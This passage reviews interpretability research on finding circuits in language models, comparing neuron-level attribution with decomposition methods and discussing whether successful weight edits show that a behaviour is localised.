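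This comparison doesn't show that factorization can replace Gao and colleagues' approach. Its sparse model kept nearly a third of its weights, far more than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. The further training also taught the factorized model to predict text, not to reproduce GPT-2's predictions, so, as with pruning and retraining, it may make different decisions from GPT-2. Yan and colleagues describe their circuits as local and non-unique, because the pieces can depend on the sample text, the starting point and the number of zeros.

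### Circuits counted in neurons

Both methods assume that a dense model's own parts are poor units of analysis. But Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Earlier comparisons had often used the entries of an MLP's output instead of its neurons, and had ranked them with integrated gradients, a noisy method that averages gradients over several partial changes to an activation.

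Arora and colleagues need only one backward pass to rank neurons. They hold certain quantities, including the attention pattern and the normalisation scale, at their values for the current input, so that each step becomes linear. They then multiply the change in a neuron's activation between two inputs by the gradient. This method is closely related to layer-wise relevance propagation.

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 MLP neurons chosen this way almost perfectly preserved the model's preference for the right verb form, as in "The parents are". Ablating them removed nearly all the preference. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a larger set of learned, rarely active features, gave circuits of about the same size. The ablations covered only MLP neurons, so the attention heads kept working.

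This result weakens the case for learning new units, but it doesn't strengthen the case for single connections. The researchers also ranked the edges between the top 1,000 neurons and had to keep about 100,000 of them to recover just over 80% of the preference. An edge here is one neuron's direct effect on another, which can pass through many weights. So a behaviour that depends on a few hundred neurons may still depend on a very large number of connections between them.

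The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, their method returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

### Editing as a test

A successful edit to a network doesn't prove that we found the part responsible for a behavior, even though knowing what a part does should let us predict what will happen when we change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used activation patching to locate the layers that mattered most when a language model recalled a fact, then edited various layers to change the fact. The patching results were almost useless for predicting which edits would work. This can happen because every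 layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override information from another.

Later work supports both sides. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) found that edits lasted better when they targeted the parts that look up a fact rather than parts chosen mainly for their effect on the output. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found that well-optimised edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model. The location of an edit can matter, but an edit's success is weak evidence that its location was special.

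Bushnaq and colleagues tested their decomposition by editing one piece by hand. The piece was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" but not on the same character elsewhere. They replaced the list it writes with one that favours the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but it had some side effects on other text.

They compared it with LoRA, which trains a small adjustment to the weights from examples. With ten examples, LoRA caused less disturbance than the hand edit on nearby text but more on text in general. With 947 examples, it caused less on both. The researchers say they cherry-picked the task because a few pieces seemed to deal only with emoticons. Because the edit replaced the piece's output, it also tests only their account of when the piece is active, not what it originally contributed.

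Yan and colleagues used one piece of their decomposition to make GPT-2 small favour "down" over "left" after "The opposite of up is". This edit disturbed seven unrelated prompts less than a LoRA edit with a similar gain did. An edit built directly from the model's activations on the original prompt, without any decomposition, did even better.

Scaling a part's activation is a more direct test, because its outgoing weights stay the same. When Arora and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" neurons, Llama still answered with a state capital, but not Austin. Across 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. Both changes fit the neurons' descriptions. Intervening on the "state" group, however, did not change the top answer, even though the researchers could choose a separate intervention strength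 for each group.
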